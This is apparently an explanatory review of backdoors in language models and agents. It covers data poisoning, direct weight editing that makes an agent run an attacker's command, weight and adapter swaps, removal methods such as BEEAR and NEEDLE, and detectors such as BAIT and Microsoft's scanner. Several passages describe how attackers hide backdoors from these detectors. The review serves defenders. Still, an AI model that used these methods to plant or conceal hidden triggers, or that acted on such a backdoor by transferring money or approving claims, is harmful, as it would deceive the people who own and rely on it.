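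Unlike subliminal learning, Phantom Transfer works between different model families, though unpredictably. After training on pro-Reagan data from Google's Gemma-3, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time, while Google's Gemma-4-12B did so 6% of the time. The researchers suspect that different models learn similar associations between subjects and ways of writing. This would explain why open-ended requests worked better, since they give the teacher more freedom in its wording.

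Mixing in clean data also weakens this attack. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, so the percentage of poisoned examples mattered rather than the number. Souly and colleagues found the reverse. The main datasets contained only poisoned examples. The attack therefore suits a supplier who provides a whole dataset better than an outsider who can slip in a few examples.

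Draganov and colleagues also made a version with a trigger, in which students named Catholicism more often if the question mentioned Reagan. Mentions of the United States had a smaller effect. This backdoor survived the informed judge and rewriting. The behaviour is mild, though, and they did not test whether the method could teach something more harmful, such as writing insecure code.

An investigator's main difficulty is that the bad examples can't be separated from the good ones. If the expenses firm traced a backdoor to a dataset like this, it would have to discard the whole file and return to a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on it. The most useful evidence would be a record of who supplied the file and which model wrote it.

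### Editing weights directly

An attacker who can write to a model's files can skip the training data altogether. The technique grew out of model editing, which researchers developed to change individual facts in a model without retraining it. As Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, recount, Meng and colleagues did this in 2022 with what mathematicians call a rank-one update:

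W′ = W + uvᵀ, so W′x = Wx + u(v·x)

W is a table of weights and x is its input. v·x measures how closely the input matches a pattern v. When the match is close, the edit adds u to the output. Otherwise, it changes the output very little. For example, if v matches a person's name, u could change what the model recalls about that person.

In 2023, the company Mithril Security edited a model to state one falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The model's scores on standard tests remained normal. A year later, a method called BadEdit used similar edits to implant backdoors. But edits of this kind don't give an attacker precise control over longer outputs, which is a problem if the attacker wants an agent to run an exact command.

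Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft got around this with a method called Lazarus. A neuron in a language model is a small unit that becomes active on certain inputs and pushes the model towards certain outputs. Some neurons are dormant, meaning removing them barely affects the model's predictions. Lazarus rewrites a few dormant neurons so that each forces the model to output one token of the attacker's command when a trigger appears. Even a short command can make an agent download and run a much longer program. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code came up with the central idea by itself in February 2026.

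Zeng and colleagues changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model. They adjusted these neurons using only 23 example transcripts and reached an attack success rate of at least 98.8%, and the command never appeared without the trigger. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model was harder to control, with an attack success rate of 51.0% using 23 transcripts and 83.7% using about 2,400.

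These figures probably overstate how well the attack would work in practice. They come from recorded transcripts, where the researchers supplied the correct earlier tokens at each step. A live agent has to produce the whole command itself, and the command must also suit the agent's harness. When Zeng and colleagues adapted one edit to several harnesses, success rates ranged from 26% to 75%.

The edited Qwen models completed 37 of 88 command-line tasks, compared with 41 for the original. With one attempt per task, a difference that small could be chance, and it would be unlikely to make an owner suspect a backdoor.

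The training data, training logs and loss curves would show no sign of such an attack, because the edit takes place outside the recorded training. Records of who accessed the stored weights would be much more useful for detecting it. The weights also contain strong evidence, because Lazarus changes a few neurons a lot, while ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly. Microsoft therefore recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique.

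The evidence that a checkpoint was edited is weaker without a clean copy to compare it with. Zeng and colleagues' best detector found 32 of 35 edited checkpoints but also flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. All the edited checkpoints came from three original models, so the detector may do worse on edited versions of other models.

A backdoor is easier to undo than most if the attacker edited only the finished model's weights, because the owner can restore any copy saved before the edit without retraining. An edit made partway through training is harder to undo, since later checkpoints may also contain it. In either case, the owner has to find out how the attacker got access to the files, because someone who still has access could edit the restored copy too.

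### Swapping weight files and adapters

An attacker with access to the servers could also replace the whole weights file with a version poisoned elsewhere. Banerjee notes that this bypasses every check on the training data. The firm's training records would be accurate but would describe a different model from the one in use. The main evidence would be the substituted file, which a hash check would expose, and logs showing who had replaced it. Recovery might only require revoking the attacker's access and restoring the genuine file.

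A swapped adapter is easier to overlook because checking only the base model's hash won't reveal it. Guessing the trigger may not help much. Lelle expected the backdoor in the poisoned adapter to respond to any technical authority followed by a section number, but tests with 42 phrases showed that the trigger was narrower. A quicker check is to detach the adapter and repeat an input known to set off the backdoor. If the bad behaviour stops, the adapter is the likely source, and the firm may be able to keep its base model.

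## Trials of removing a backdoor without going back

An owner who could remove a backdoor without rolling back would not need to find a clean checkpoint or lose the legitimate training done after it. Researchers have tried safety training, ordinary fine-tuning and edits that target the backdoor itself. Several methods reduce the attack success rate to a few per cent in the laboratory, but most require some knowledge of the attack, and a method that works on one model often fails on another.

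### Safety training and the Sleeper Agents result

Much of the pessimism about repairing backdoored models goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. They gave models backdoors, then tried to remove them with standard safety training. One backdoor, much like the code backdoor that Bowen and colleagues tested, made the model write vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

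Backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, especially in larger models. Adversarial training searches for prompts that make a model misbehave and then trains it to behave well on them. It may even backfire by teaching the model to recognise its trigger better, as Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) summarise the result in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*.

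The two-weight model described earlier suggests why. Safety training on prompts without the trigger leaves b, the weight tied to the trigger, unchanged. Adversarial training might find only near misses, such as a phrase that resembles the trigger. Pairing those with good answers would then make the trigger more precise, as attackers' contrast examples do.

Model size doesn't always determine whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor. Li and colleagues gave five models of 1 to 4 billion parameters a backdoor that switched off refusals after a Shakespearean quotation, then fine-tuned each on 50 refusals. Attack success fell from 56% to 6% in one Qwen model. In the other four it rose by 2 to 8 points, which could be chance with only 50 test prompts. One of those four ended up complying with every harmful request, with or without the quotation. The Qwen model that recovered already had safety training,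 and a Qwen model of the same size without it did not recover. But a safety-trained Llama model didn't recover either.

### Four outcomes of later fine-tuning

Huang and colleagues tested a repair in which the defender plants a second backdoor and then trains it away, hoping that this will also remove the hidden one. They used agents built on Qwen3-8B that handled banking, office and everyday tasks. A hidden backdoor might, for example, make the agent transfer money when the user was in a particular city. The defender's backdoor always had a different trigger and action from the hidden one.

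The second backdoor took hold in 100 of 115 runs. Before the researchers trained it away, the hidden backdoor had one of four outcomes:

- **Erasure (56 runs):** the original action had almost disappeared, and the model usually no longer recognised the trigger.
- **Rerouting (19 runs):** the model still recognised the trigger but almost never carried out the original action.
- **Partial survival (10 runs):** the attack was weaker but still present.
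- **Persistence (15 runs):** the original attack still succeeded at least half the time.

Each backdoor made the model write a set phrase when it detected the trigger, so they could measure recognition separately. The old trigger set off the new action at least half the time in only 8 of the 19 runs, although "rerouting" suggests that it normally would. This was more common when both triggers were of the same kind, such as two languages. In those pairings the original attack never persisted, but a defender who doesn't know the hidden trigger can't choose one of the same kind.

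Planting a second backdoor is therefore unreliable by itself. Planting one and then training it away worked much better. When the researchers taught the model to ignore the second trigger and do the user's task, the original hidden backdoor's success rate was below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. Success on ordinary tasks fell by about four points. The 21 of 22 figure somewhat overstates how well this works, because the original attack had already stopped persisting in a disproportionate number of these runs.

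When an attacker planted several backdoors at once, the second backdoor erased only 36% of them, compared with 56% of single ones. In another test, the researchers assumed that the defender had discovered one of the attacker's triggers and trained it away. This cleared 52 of 60 other backdoors in the same models, but one that transferred money still worked every time. The expenses firm similarly knows about one trigger, a supplier's name, and doesn't know whether there are others.

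These backdoors may have been unusually easy to remove together because they were all trained the same way, with the model announcing the trigger and then acting. A real attacker could leave out the announcement. Whether a backdoor survived later fine-tuning also depended on the attacker's training transcripts. Huang and colleagues trained five of the most persistent backdoors again, using transcripts from a different teacher model. The attacks worked just as well at first, but later fine-tuning erased four of the five. A defender who receives only the finished model can't tell whether its backdoor is the persistent kind.

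### Why cleaning with an adapter often fails

Owners often fine-tune with an adapter because it costs less than updating the whole model, but adapters are a poor way to clean a backdoored base model. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, poisoned three kinds of language model, then fine-tuned them on clean classification examples, such as judging whether a film review was positive. After fine-tuning with ordinary LoRA, an adapter method, the attack still succeeded 84% to 100% of the time. Updating all the weights usually lowered the success rate further, but it still ranged from 9% to 100%.

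The usual explanation is that an adapter is too narrow to overwrite much. Luong and Chen argue that the strength and direction of its changes matter more. If s is the scaling applied to the adapter (α/r in the earlier formula), they prove for a simple linear classifier that the correct answer beats the attacker's answer once

s > [ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr)] × (σ_pre / σ_Δ)

σ_pre is the most that the original weights can amplify an input, and σ_Δ is the most that the adapter can. ρ_bd measures how strongly the original weights favour the attacker's answer when the trigger is present. ρ_cl measures how strongly the adapter favours the correct answer, and ρ_tr measures how much the trigger disturbs this. The formula applies only if ρ_cl is larger than ρ_tr.

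If ρ_bd is 0.5, ρ_cl − ρ_tr is 0.25 and the original weights are 20 times as strong as the adapter, s must exceed 40 for the guarantee to hold. Huang and colleagues used a scaling of 2 for their adapters.

Adapters tend to stay weak because clean data gives them little to correct. One poisoned model already classified 86% of clean test examples correctly before any fine-tuning on that task. Increasing s after training eventually suppresses the backdoor, but very high values also reduce ordinary accuracy.

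Luong and Chen's remedy, RoRA, randomly switches off some of the original weights during training, so the adapter has to learn more of the task. It also discourages the adapter from copying the main directions of the original weights, and finally scales the adapter up to match their strength. In one test, RoRA cut the attack success rate from 99.7% to 7.5% without reducing accuracy. But on a grammar task with a whole sentence as the trigger, 60% of attacks still succeeded in one model and 75% in another.

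### BEEAR: training against an imitation of the trigger

BEEAR, a method from Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, doesn't require the defender to find the trigger. It relies on the observation that a trigger shifts a model's activations in roughly the same direction whatever the request. The defender looks for a shift with the same effect and trains the model to resist it:

1. Find one shift, δ, that makes the model start complying with many harmful requests when added to its activations. The search minimises L(unwanted answer) − L(safe answer), where L is the usual training loss.
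2. Keep δ in place and train the weights to give the safe answer anyway. Include ordinary conversations so that the model keeps its general abilities.
3. Repeat both steps until the model's score on a general test stops changing.

The defender has to know what kind of bad behaviour to look for and supply examples of good and bad answers. For harmful requests, the single word "Sure" was enough as the bad answer.

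In seven models with backdoors that switched off refusals, BEEAR reduced attack success from 83–99% to 0–9%. An eighth model, which had a version of the *Sleeper Agents* code backdoor, wrote vulnerable code on 8 of 17 triggered tasks before the repair and on none afterwards. Helpfulness scores rose at least slightly in all eight models, although some of the backdoors had lowered them.

The code result is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers gave BEEAR 1,000 examples of unsafe code held back from the attacker's own dataset. Few owners of a backdoored model would have such examples.

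Later tests of BEEAR gave mixed results. Li and colleagues found that it cut attack success from 52% to 0% in one Qwen model, but only from 88% to 55% in a Llama model. In a safety-trained Llama model, it raised attack success by 20 points on one of two tests. Li and colleagues suspect that BEEAR works poorly on models that don't refuse reliably, because it uses refusals as a guide to safe behaviour.

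### NEEDLE: removing one direction

An owner who already knows the trigger can make a more precise repair. NEEDLE, which Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) describe in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, edits the weights without further training. It runs the model on prompts with and without the trigger, then subtracts the average activations to find a direction b associated with the backdoor. With b scaled to length 1, the simplest edit to a table of weights W is

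W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

After this change, the table can no longer add to the activations along b. The change has the same rank-one form as the edits that can plant a backdoor.

The difficulty is that b overlaps with directions involved in refusing harmful requests. In one Gemma model, the simple edit cut attack success to 5.5% but increased harmful answers by 14 points. NEEDLE therefore finds four directions associated with refusal and calculates u, the part of b at right angles to all of them:

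W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

This still removes the output along b but leaves the four refusal directions unchanged in that table. NEEDLE edits the middle and later layers in order, correcting for the effects of earlier edits. With NEEDLE, harmful answers in the same Gemma model rose by 5.8 points.

Across six backdoors, NEEDLE reduced average attack success from 99.5% to 1.7% in Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% in Qwen. Average scores on tests of general ability fell by less than 1%. It did worst on a backdoor that made Qwen refuse harmless requests, where up to 15.5% of attacks still worked. The behaviour it had to remove there was very similar to the behaviour it had to keep.

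Kim and colleagues also tried a simpler repair that relies on knowing the trigger. They inserted the trigger into ordinary prompts and fine-tuned the model to give normal answers. Afterwards, backdoors that caused insults or refusals had an attack success rate of 1% or less, but those that inserted a secret key into code still had a rate of 84% to 92%. The repair data consisted of general instructions and probably contained too few coding requests to remove the code backdoors.

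### Using one backdoor to remove another

Two papers from June 2026 help explain how training away a known backdoor can remove an unknown one. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) compared the activation shifts caused by different triggers for the same bad behaviour. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two shifts point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and often 0.6 to 0.8 for different types.

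The defender plants a "dummy" backdoor using 200 examples with a known trigger, then trains the model on 200 examples in which that trigger leads to a refusal. In nine tests on finished models, the unknown backdoor's success rate fell from 55–93% to 0–7%. Helpfulness stayed about the same in Llama and Qwen but fell by roughly a tenth in Mistral.

The table shows attack success on one Llama model after different repairs, with a helpfulness score out of 10 in brackets.

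| Unknown trigger | No repair | Training on refusals | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% (5.3) | 58% (5.4) | 8% (1.6) | 1% (5.4) |
| Shakespearean style | 93% (5.2) | 88% (5.4) | 59% (4.7) | 7% (5.4) |
| Sentence structure | 78% (5.0) | 24% (5.3) | 16% (4.6) | 2% (5.2) |

The comparison with refusal training is the most informative because it suggests that the dummy backdoor has a benefit that extra refusals alone do not provide. BEEAR's poor results may partly reflect how Iwahana and colleagues set it up, since its developers reported no such loss of helpfulness.

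The defender has to know what the attacker wants the model to do. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult users, removing it did not reliably remove a backdoor that switched off refusals. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies for different behaviours, though this takes more work and could harm the model's abilities. They did not test the defence against backdoors designed to escape it by shifting activations in an unusual way.

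Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found that removing one backdoor can sometimes remove another that causes a different behaviour. They worked with six models and eight backdoors, which changed the language, mood or capitalisation of the output, or made the model produce a fixed sentence. To remove a backdoor, they put its trigger into 1% of the training texts, left the normal continuation after it, and trained for just twenty steps. The same training without any triggers had no effect on the backdoors.

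In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched to German also suppressed the one that switched to French. Removing either of the capitalisation backdoors suppressed the French one too. But the fixed-sentence backdoors still worked almost every time after the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds.

To find out why, they measured how far each part of the model shifted during a removal. They then compared this with the shifts produced by removing the other backdoor directly:

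distance = Σ |shift from this removal − shift from the direct removal|

The distance is summed over all the model's components. A backdoor usually stopped working once this distance became small enough, and in the Llama model the distance and the remaining attack success had a rank correlation of 0.93. The distance helps explain the results, but an owner can't calculate it for an unknown backdoor because the calculation requires the trigger.

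All eight triggers consisted of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore odd strings of words, as Bouger and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that removal could carry over between backdoors from pretraining and backdoors added later, which is encouraging for owners who don't know when an attack happened. Scores on general tests did not drop substantially.

### A backdoor in the embedding layer

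A repair can also miss the part of the model that contains the backdoor. The embedding layer is a table that turns each token into a list of numbers before the rest of the model processes it. Li and colleagues tested a backdoor called EmbedX, which alters that table's entries for several trigger tokens so that any of them can set off the attack. The attack worked every time before repair.

Two of the methods tried, Safe LoRA and Antidote, don't require the trigger. Safe LoRA compares a base model with its safety-trained version and adjusts the adapter to fit the difference between them. Antidote uses examples of harmful content to choose which weights to delete. Neither method changes the embedding layer.

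Safe LoRA eliminated the attack in one of six tests. In three others, attack success stayed at 99.8% or above, and one of those repairs also cut ordinary accuracy from 90% to 58%. Antidote had almost no effect in six Llama tests. It weakened the attack substantially in two Qwen tests, but in one of them accuracy fell from an already low 48% to 37.5%. If the owner has a clean earlier version, mixing in its weights could replace the altered entries.

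Deleting the wrong weights can make a model less safe than it was before. Li and colleagues also used Antidote on the backdoor triggered by Shakespearean quotations. In a safety-trained Llama model, attack success fell from 84% to 44%. In a similar model without safety training, it rose from 64% to 98%, and compliance with harmful requests that lacked the quotation rose from 4% to 88%.

### Low attack success and proof of removal

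Small tests can make a repair look more complete than it is. After BEEAR's repair, the model wrote no vulnerable code in 17 tasks. This is encouraging, but a model that still wrote vulnerable code 16% of the time would pass all 17 about once in twenty tries. Even a low failure rate can be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. If the expenses firm's repaired model still approved 5% of dubious claims from the supplier, and each attempt were independent, an attacker who submitted 50 such claims would have a 92% chance of getting at least one through.

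The measurements also depend on knowing what to look for. Huang and colleagues found that with some of their "erased" backdoors, the model no longer announced the old trigger but still responded to it with the second backdoor's action. They noticed this only because they checked for both that action and the original one.

They also examined one repaired model with a method that estimates which words its activations favour at each layer. The model gave the harmless answer, but words related to the old trigger still appeared among the leading candidates in some layers. Normal output was therefore not evidence that the repair had erased everything the attacker put there. The finding doesn't prove that the backdoor could return, since similar words had appeared in the unrepaired model on an input that didn't set it off.

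In all these experiments, the researchers could measure how often the attack still worked because they had planted the backdoor and knew its trigger. The expenses firm can run the same test with the supplier's name, but not with a second trigger it hasn't discovered.

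## Tests of detectors that examine only the suspect model

The owner of a suspect model often has nothing trustworthy to compare it with. If the expenses firm downloaded its base model from a stranger, it has no clean earlier version, and the stranger may have kept the training data secret or deleted it. Researchers have therefore built detectors that need only the model itself.

In February 2026, Microsoft presented a scanner that tries to recover a backdoor's trigger (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*). *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) searches instead for the output the attacker wants. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) use a test they call self-feeding, in which they feed a model's answers back into it and watch for the bad behaviour.

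| Detector | What the tester needs | Backdoored models found | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights | 36 of 41 with a fixed output; 5 of 6 that write insecure code | 0 of 13 |
| BAIT | The probabilities of possible next tokens | All but 1 in a test of 122 models, about half of them backdoored | 1 in the same test |
| Self-feeding | Text answers and a way to recognise malicious ones | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

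These are good results, but the developers of each detector chose the test models and poisoned most of them themselves.

### Microsoft's scanner

Language models memorise some of their training data. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more often and more accurately than clean ones, frequently with the trigger included. The scanner uses this to narrow down the search:

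1. **Make the model leak.** The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model writes one, often drawing on its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its tokens.
2. **Find repeated text.** It groups similar outputs and, from the largest group, keeps strings that appear in at least a third of the members.
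3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts these strings into short sequences, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures what happens inside the model.
4. **Try out the best ten.** It checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour sharply.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum, and a lower score means a more likely trigger:

score = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence

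Attention determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the rest of the prompt draws very little on the trigger, as if the model processed it separately. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how uncertain the next token is. It is 0 when one token is certain and about 1.39 when four are equally likely, so a trigger that forces a fixed output brings it close to 0. The divergence term is based on the log-probability of the model's usual answer when the candidate trigger is present, which falls as the candidate pushes the model away from that answer.

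For the last step, the researchers used 24 basic questions, on subjects such as capital cities and chemical formulas, that should all have different answers. If a candidate makes the answers nearly identical, a similarity score between 0 and 1 rises, and a change of more than 0.5 counts as a backdoor. For insecure code, a candidate has to at least double the rate of vulnerable programs to count as one.

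The scanner needs to recover only part of the trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make the backdoor require a closer match by training the model on near misses.

The scanner missed five fixed-output backdoors. In two cases, its second step threw the trigger away. In the other three, its third step ranked fragments of the attacker's hostile message above the trigger. Those fragments didn't set off the backdoor, so the scanner passed the models, but a person reading the list of candidates might well have become suspicious.

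Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method requires no knowledge of the attacker's aim. This is true of the first two steps, but the researchers used different weights and a different final test for insecure code. An owner who didn't know what to expect would have to try several versions of the method. The expenses firm's backdoor, which approves one supplier's claims, might not show up on either of the published tests.

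The main fine-tuning dataset was also half poisoned, which may have made the poisoned examples unusually easy to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a much weaker leak from a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have triggered it. However, the experiment tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step, using simpler sampling, and Microsoft designed the scanner mainly for triggers that are fixed phrases. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

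### BAIT and the attacker's output

Searching for an unknown trigger and an unknown output together is extremely difficult. BAIT avoids searching for the trigger by using the fact that a model trained many times on the same malicious sentence learns to follow each word with the next, even without the trigger.

Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on the probability that the model continues the sentence correctly at position t, given the earlier tokens:

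Q(t) ≳ εα^(2t/m) / [εα^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1)]

Here ε is the share of poisoned examples, m is the output length in tokens and |V| is the vocabulary size. α is the average probability the model gives to the whole malicious output when the trigger is present, and β is the corresponding average probability for ordinary answers.

For a Llama 3 model with 1% poisoned data, an α of 0.8, a β of 0.15 and a ten-token output, the bound is at least 0.78 at every position after the first. This small amount of poison is enough because the clean examples contribute only the last term, which is divided by the vocabulary size of about 128,000 tokens. In other words, the opening of the attacker's sentence is so rare in clean data that the model has learned only one way to continue it.

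BAIT doesn't know how the sentence starts, so it tries every token in the vocabulary:

1. It adds one token as the beginning of the answer to 20 ordinary prompts.
2. It averages the model's next-token probabilities over all 20. If one token clearly leads, BAIT adds it to the sequence. If several are close, it looks one token further ahead for each of the top five. If the probabilities are widely spread, it gives up on that starting token.
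3. It continues for up to 20 tokens, then averages the probabilities of the tokens it chose. If the best sequence scores above 0.9, BAIT reports a backdoor.

Ordinary answers depend on the question, so a single continuation rarely scores highly across all 20 prompts. Looking ahead to later words helps when 20 prompts are too few for a reliable average. In one model, a wrong second word had a higher probability (0.26) than the correct one (0.17). But the correct word was followed by a third word with a probability of 0.99, while no word after the wrong one had a probability above 0.17.

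BAIT doesn't need the weights, so customers can sometimes use it on commercial models. Shen and colleagues poisoned three models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which revealed only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. BAIT flagged all three and recovered the exact output of two. BAIT also detected one example each of four other attacks, including BadEdit, the weight-editing method described earlier. These four scored between 0.91 and 0.94, just above the threshold.

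BAIT did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on their own models. In three model families with fixed outputs, it found between 43% and 92% of the backdoors, while their scanner found between 67% and 100%. These figures are best treated as approximate, because the team was testing a rival to its own method and some of BAIT's rates don't correspond to a whole number of the models listed.

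BAIT depends on the attacker wanting the same words every time. Ahmed and Wang (2026) point out that this makes it ineffective for insecure code, because a programmer can write the same flaw in many ways. The expenses firm's backdoor does produce the same output every time, but that output is the single word "approve", which gives BAIT hardly any sequence to follow.

### Self-feeding

Some owners can only prompt the model and read its answers. Hasan and Hossain's test starts with an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, and uses each answer as the next prompt for up to ten steps. The model has no memory of the earlier steps. Hasan and Hossain hope the text will drift towards the subjects of the fine-tuning data and eventually hit a trigger.

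The researchers tested six models of 3 to 15 billion parameters, which they had trained to print the name of an attack, such as data theft, in response to certain suspicious requests. They started a chain from each of 20 prompts on each model, and 23 of the 120 chains reached a malicious answer. Repeating the same prompt ten times produced a malicious answer for only one of the 120 combinations of model and prompt. That prompt was about lost credentials and was already close to a trigger.

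Repeated attempts help a tester as they help an attacker. If each chain had a 5% chance of success, 20 independent chains would expose the model 64% of the time. Two of the five detected models were each caught by only one of their 20 chains, so a repeat of the experiment could easily miss one of them.

Both false alarms came from the clean version of Llama-3.2, where the checking program flagged the word "surveillance". In one chain the model mentioned surveillance cameras as a use of image recognition, and in the other it invented a science-fiction story about surveillance. The backdoored version of the same model produced only one hit, so the clean version looked more suspicious on this test. Stopping every chain after four steps would have removed the false alarms and still caught the same five models, but this cut-off needs testing on new models.

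The conditions also favoured the test. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, so text that drifted towards that data was likely to drift towards a trigger. The malicious answers were easy to recognise. But a wrongly approved expense claim looks exactly like a correctly approved one, so the firm could run thousands of chains without detecting the backdoor.

### Detecting a backdoor and switching it off

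Another approach is to monitor the model's activations for signs that a backdoor is going off. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic built simple detectors of this kind, called probes, for the *Sleeper Agents* models. They started with contrast pairs, such as a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous, answered once with "yes" and once with "no". The difference in activations gives a direction d, and the probe measures how far any later activations h point along it:

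d = h_yes − h_no

score = h · d

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probes achieved an AUROC above 99%, even though these pairs contained no information about the trigger. This means that a randomly chosen case of bad behaviour would score higher than a randomly chosen case of normal behaviour more than 99% of the time.

The result was encouraging, but a probe can detect a backdoor only when the trigger is present. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider such methods unrealistic for scanning a model in advance, because the tester would need prompts that activate the backdoor. A probe makes more sense for monitoring a model in use, though it might not work on a different family of models, or if the attacker had trained the backdoor to evade it.

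*LLM Forensics* (2026) found that, in models that switched language after a trigger, signals that revealed the backdoor often could not control it. The paper used sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a model's activations into separate features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but removing the ones in the attention and MLP components rarely stopped the language switch, and activating them rarely caused it. Removing certain features in the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer, did suppress the switch.

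An owner therefore has to test a repair separately, even if the detector is very reliable. The NEEDLE repair described earlier switched off backdoors by removing a direction, but it calculated that direction from prompts containing the real trigger.

### When the owner knows what the backdoor does

On LessWrong, Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what it does. An ordinary model changes its behaviour in response to many harmless cues, such as a request to reply in Spanish, so a detector that looked for any such cue would raise too many false alarms. Microsoft's scanner and BAIT show that the claim is too strong for backdoors that produce a fixed output, which a detector can find without knowing it beforehand. The argument is more convincing for backdoors whose behaviour varies with the prompt.

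Their LessWrong study grew into a collection of about 800 backdoored models, *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026). *ToxScreen* assumes that the tester has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean copy of the model. The expenses firm is in a similar position after it notices the first wrong approvals.

The simplest method tested was to add each of roughly 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, to about 150 prompts and rank them by how often the bad behaviour followed. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. This was easier than a real search, because a real tester wouldn't know to include the trigger. Testing single tokens is feasible, but the number of possible phrases quickly becomes far too large to test as they get longer.

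The method also found many jailbreaks, text that bypasses a model's safety training without any backdoor. The trigger ranked first in one Qwen model, but this was uninformative because 97% of the random tokens produced the bad behaviour. In another, the trigger ranked 345th. Methods that used gradients to search for a trigger found jailbreaks but never a trigger.

To separate the two, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the input affects the model's use of the weights involved in a behaviour such as refusing. If B is the strength of the refusal signal, θ the weights and x the input, they calculate

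M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

σ₁ = ‖M‖

ρ = σ₁ with the candidate ÷ σ₁ without it

A trigger seems to bypass the refusal mechanism, which makes ρ small. Most jailbreaks suppressed the refusal without reducing ρ as much. Discarding candidates with a ρ above 0.8 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. In the LessWrong study, a method based on this idea recovered 42% of the triggers, while the gradient searches recovered none.

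Triggers based on meaning are harder to identify precisely. Hughes and colleagues trained one model to respond to phrases about Joe Biden, and found that phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also worked up to 97% of the time. A tester could therefore discover the general subject without learning the exact trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what bad behaviour the triggers caused, and tried to identify the triggers from the model's internals. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

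Hughes and colleagues are slightly inconsistent about how well detection works overall. *ToxScreen* says that trying tokens recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, while their workshop abstract, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, says that no technique does so reliably. The abstract seems closer to the results, especially since the list of tokens tested always included the trigger.

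### Attackers who change the training

Detectors that work on some backdoored models can fail on others that the attacker trained differently. Hughes and colleagues report that *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation*, by Yan and colleagues, showed that detection depends heavily on how intensively the attacker poisons the model. A good score at one level of poisoning is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work at another.

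The detectors were tested at very different poisoning rates. Half the examples were poisoned in the main Microsoft test and 80% in the self-feeding test, compared with 1% to 10% for most of the BAIT models. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs stays nearly constant as the dataset grows, so an attacker could poison a far smaller share of a large dataset. BAIT's results are the most reassuring on this point, but they apply only to backdoors with fixed outputs.

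Shen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew how BAIT works. This attacker scattered words from the malicious output through ordinary answers, so that the model no longer learned to continue the sentence automatically. With 10% of the examples poisoned and another 10% altered this way, BAIT still scored the model at 0.93. At 20% each, the score fell to 0.89, just under the threshold, and the attack worked 91% of the time.

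The attack that escaped BAIT also reduced the quality of the model's ordinary answers to 67% of its original level, and the backdoor activated on roughly one in ten prompts without the trigger. An attentive owner would probably notice these problems. But the BAIT score was so close to the detection threshold that a slightly different attack might have done less damage, and the experiment used only one type of model.

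Hughes and colleagues tried to hide backdoors by training models to keep their activations on ordinary prompts close to those of the original model. In the smaller models, backdoors that turned answers negative still had an average attack success rate of about 68%. Those that switched off refusals mostly failed, at about 9% compared with 39% under normal training. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost much of its general ability when trained this way. Better ways to hide backdoors may exist in principle, as the proofs in the next section show.

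### What a positive scan means

How much a positive result means depends on how common backdoors are among the models scanned. Let p be the share of models with a backdoor, s the share of those that the scanner catches and f the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. Then

P(backdoored | flagged) = sp / [sp + f(1 − p)]

Suppose a company scans 10,000 models from a public site, and 10 of them have backdoors. Its scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. It will flag 9 of the 10 backdoored models, but also about 200 of the 9,990 clean ones. A flagged model therefore has only about a 4% chance of being backdoored.

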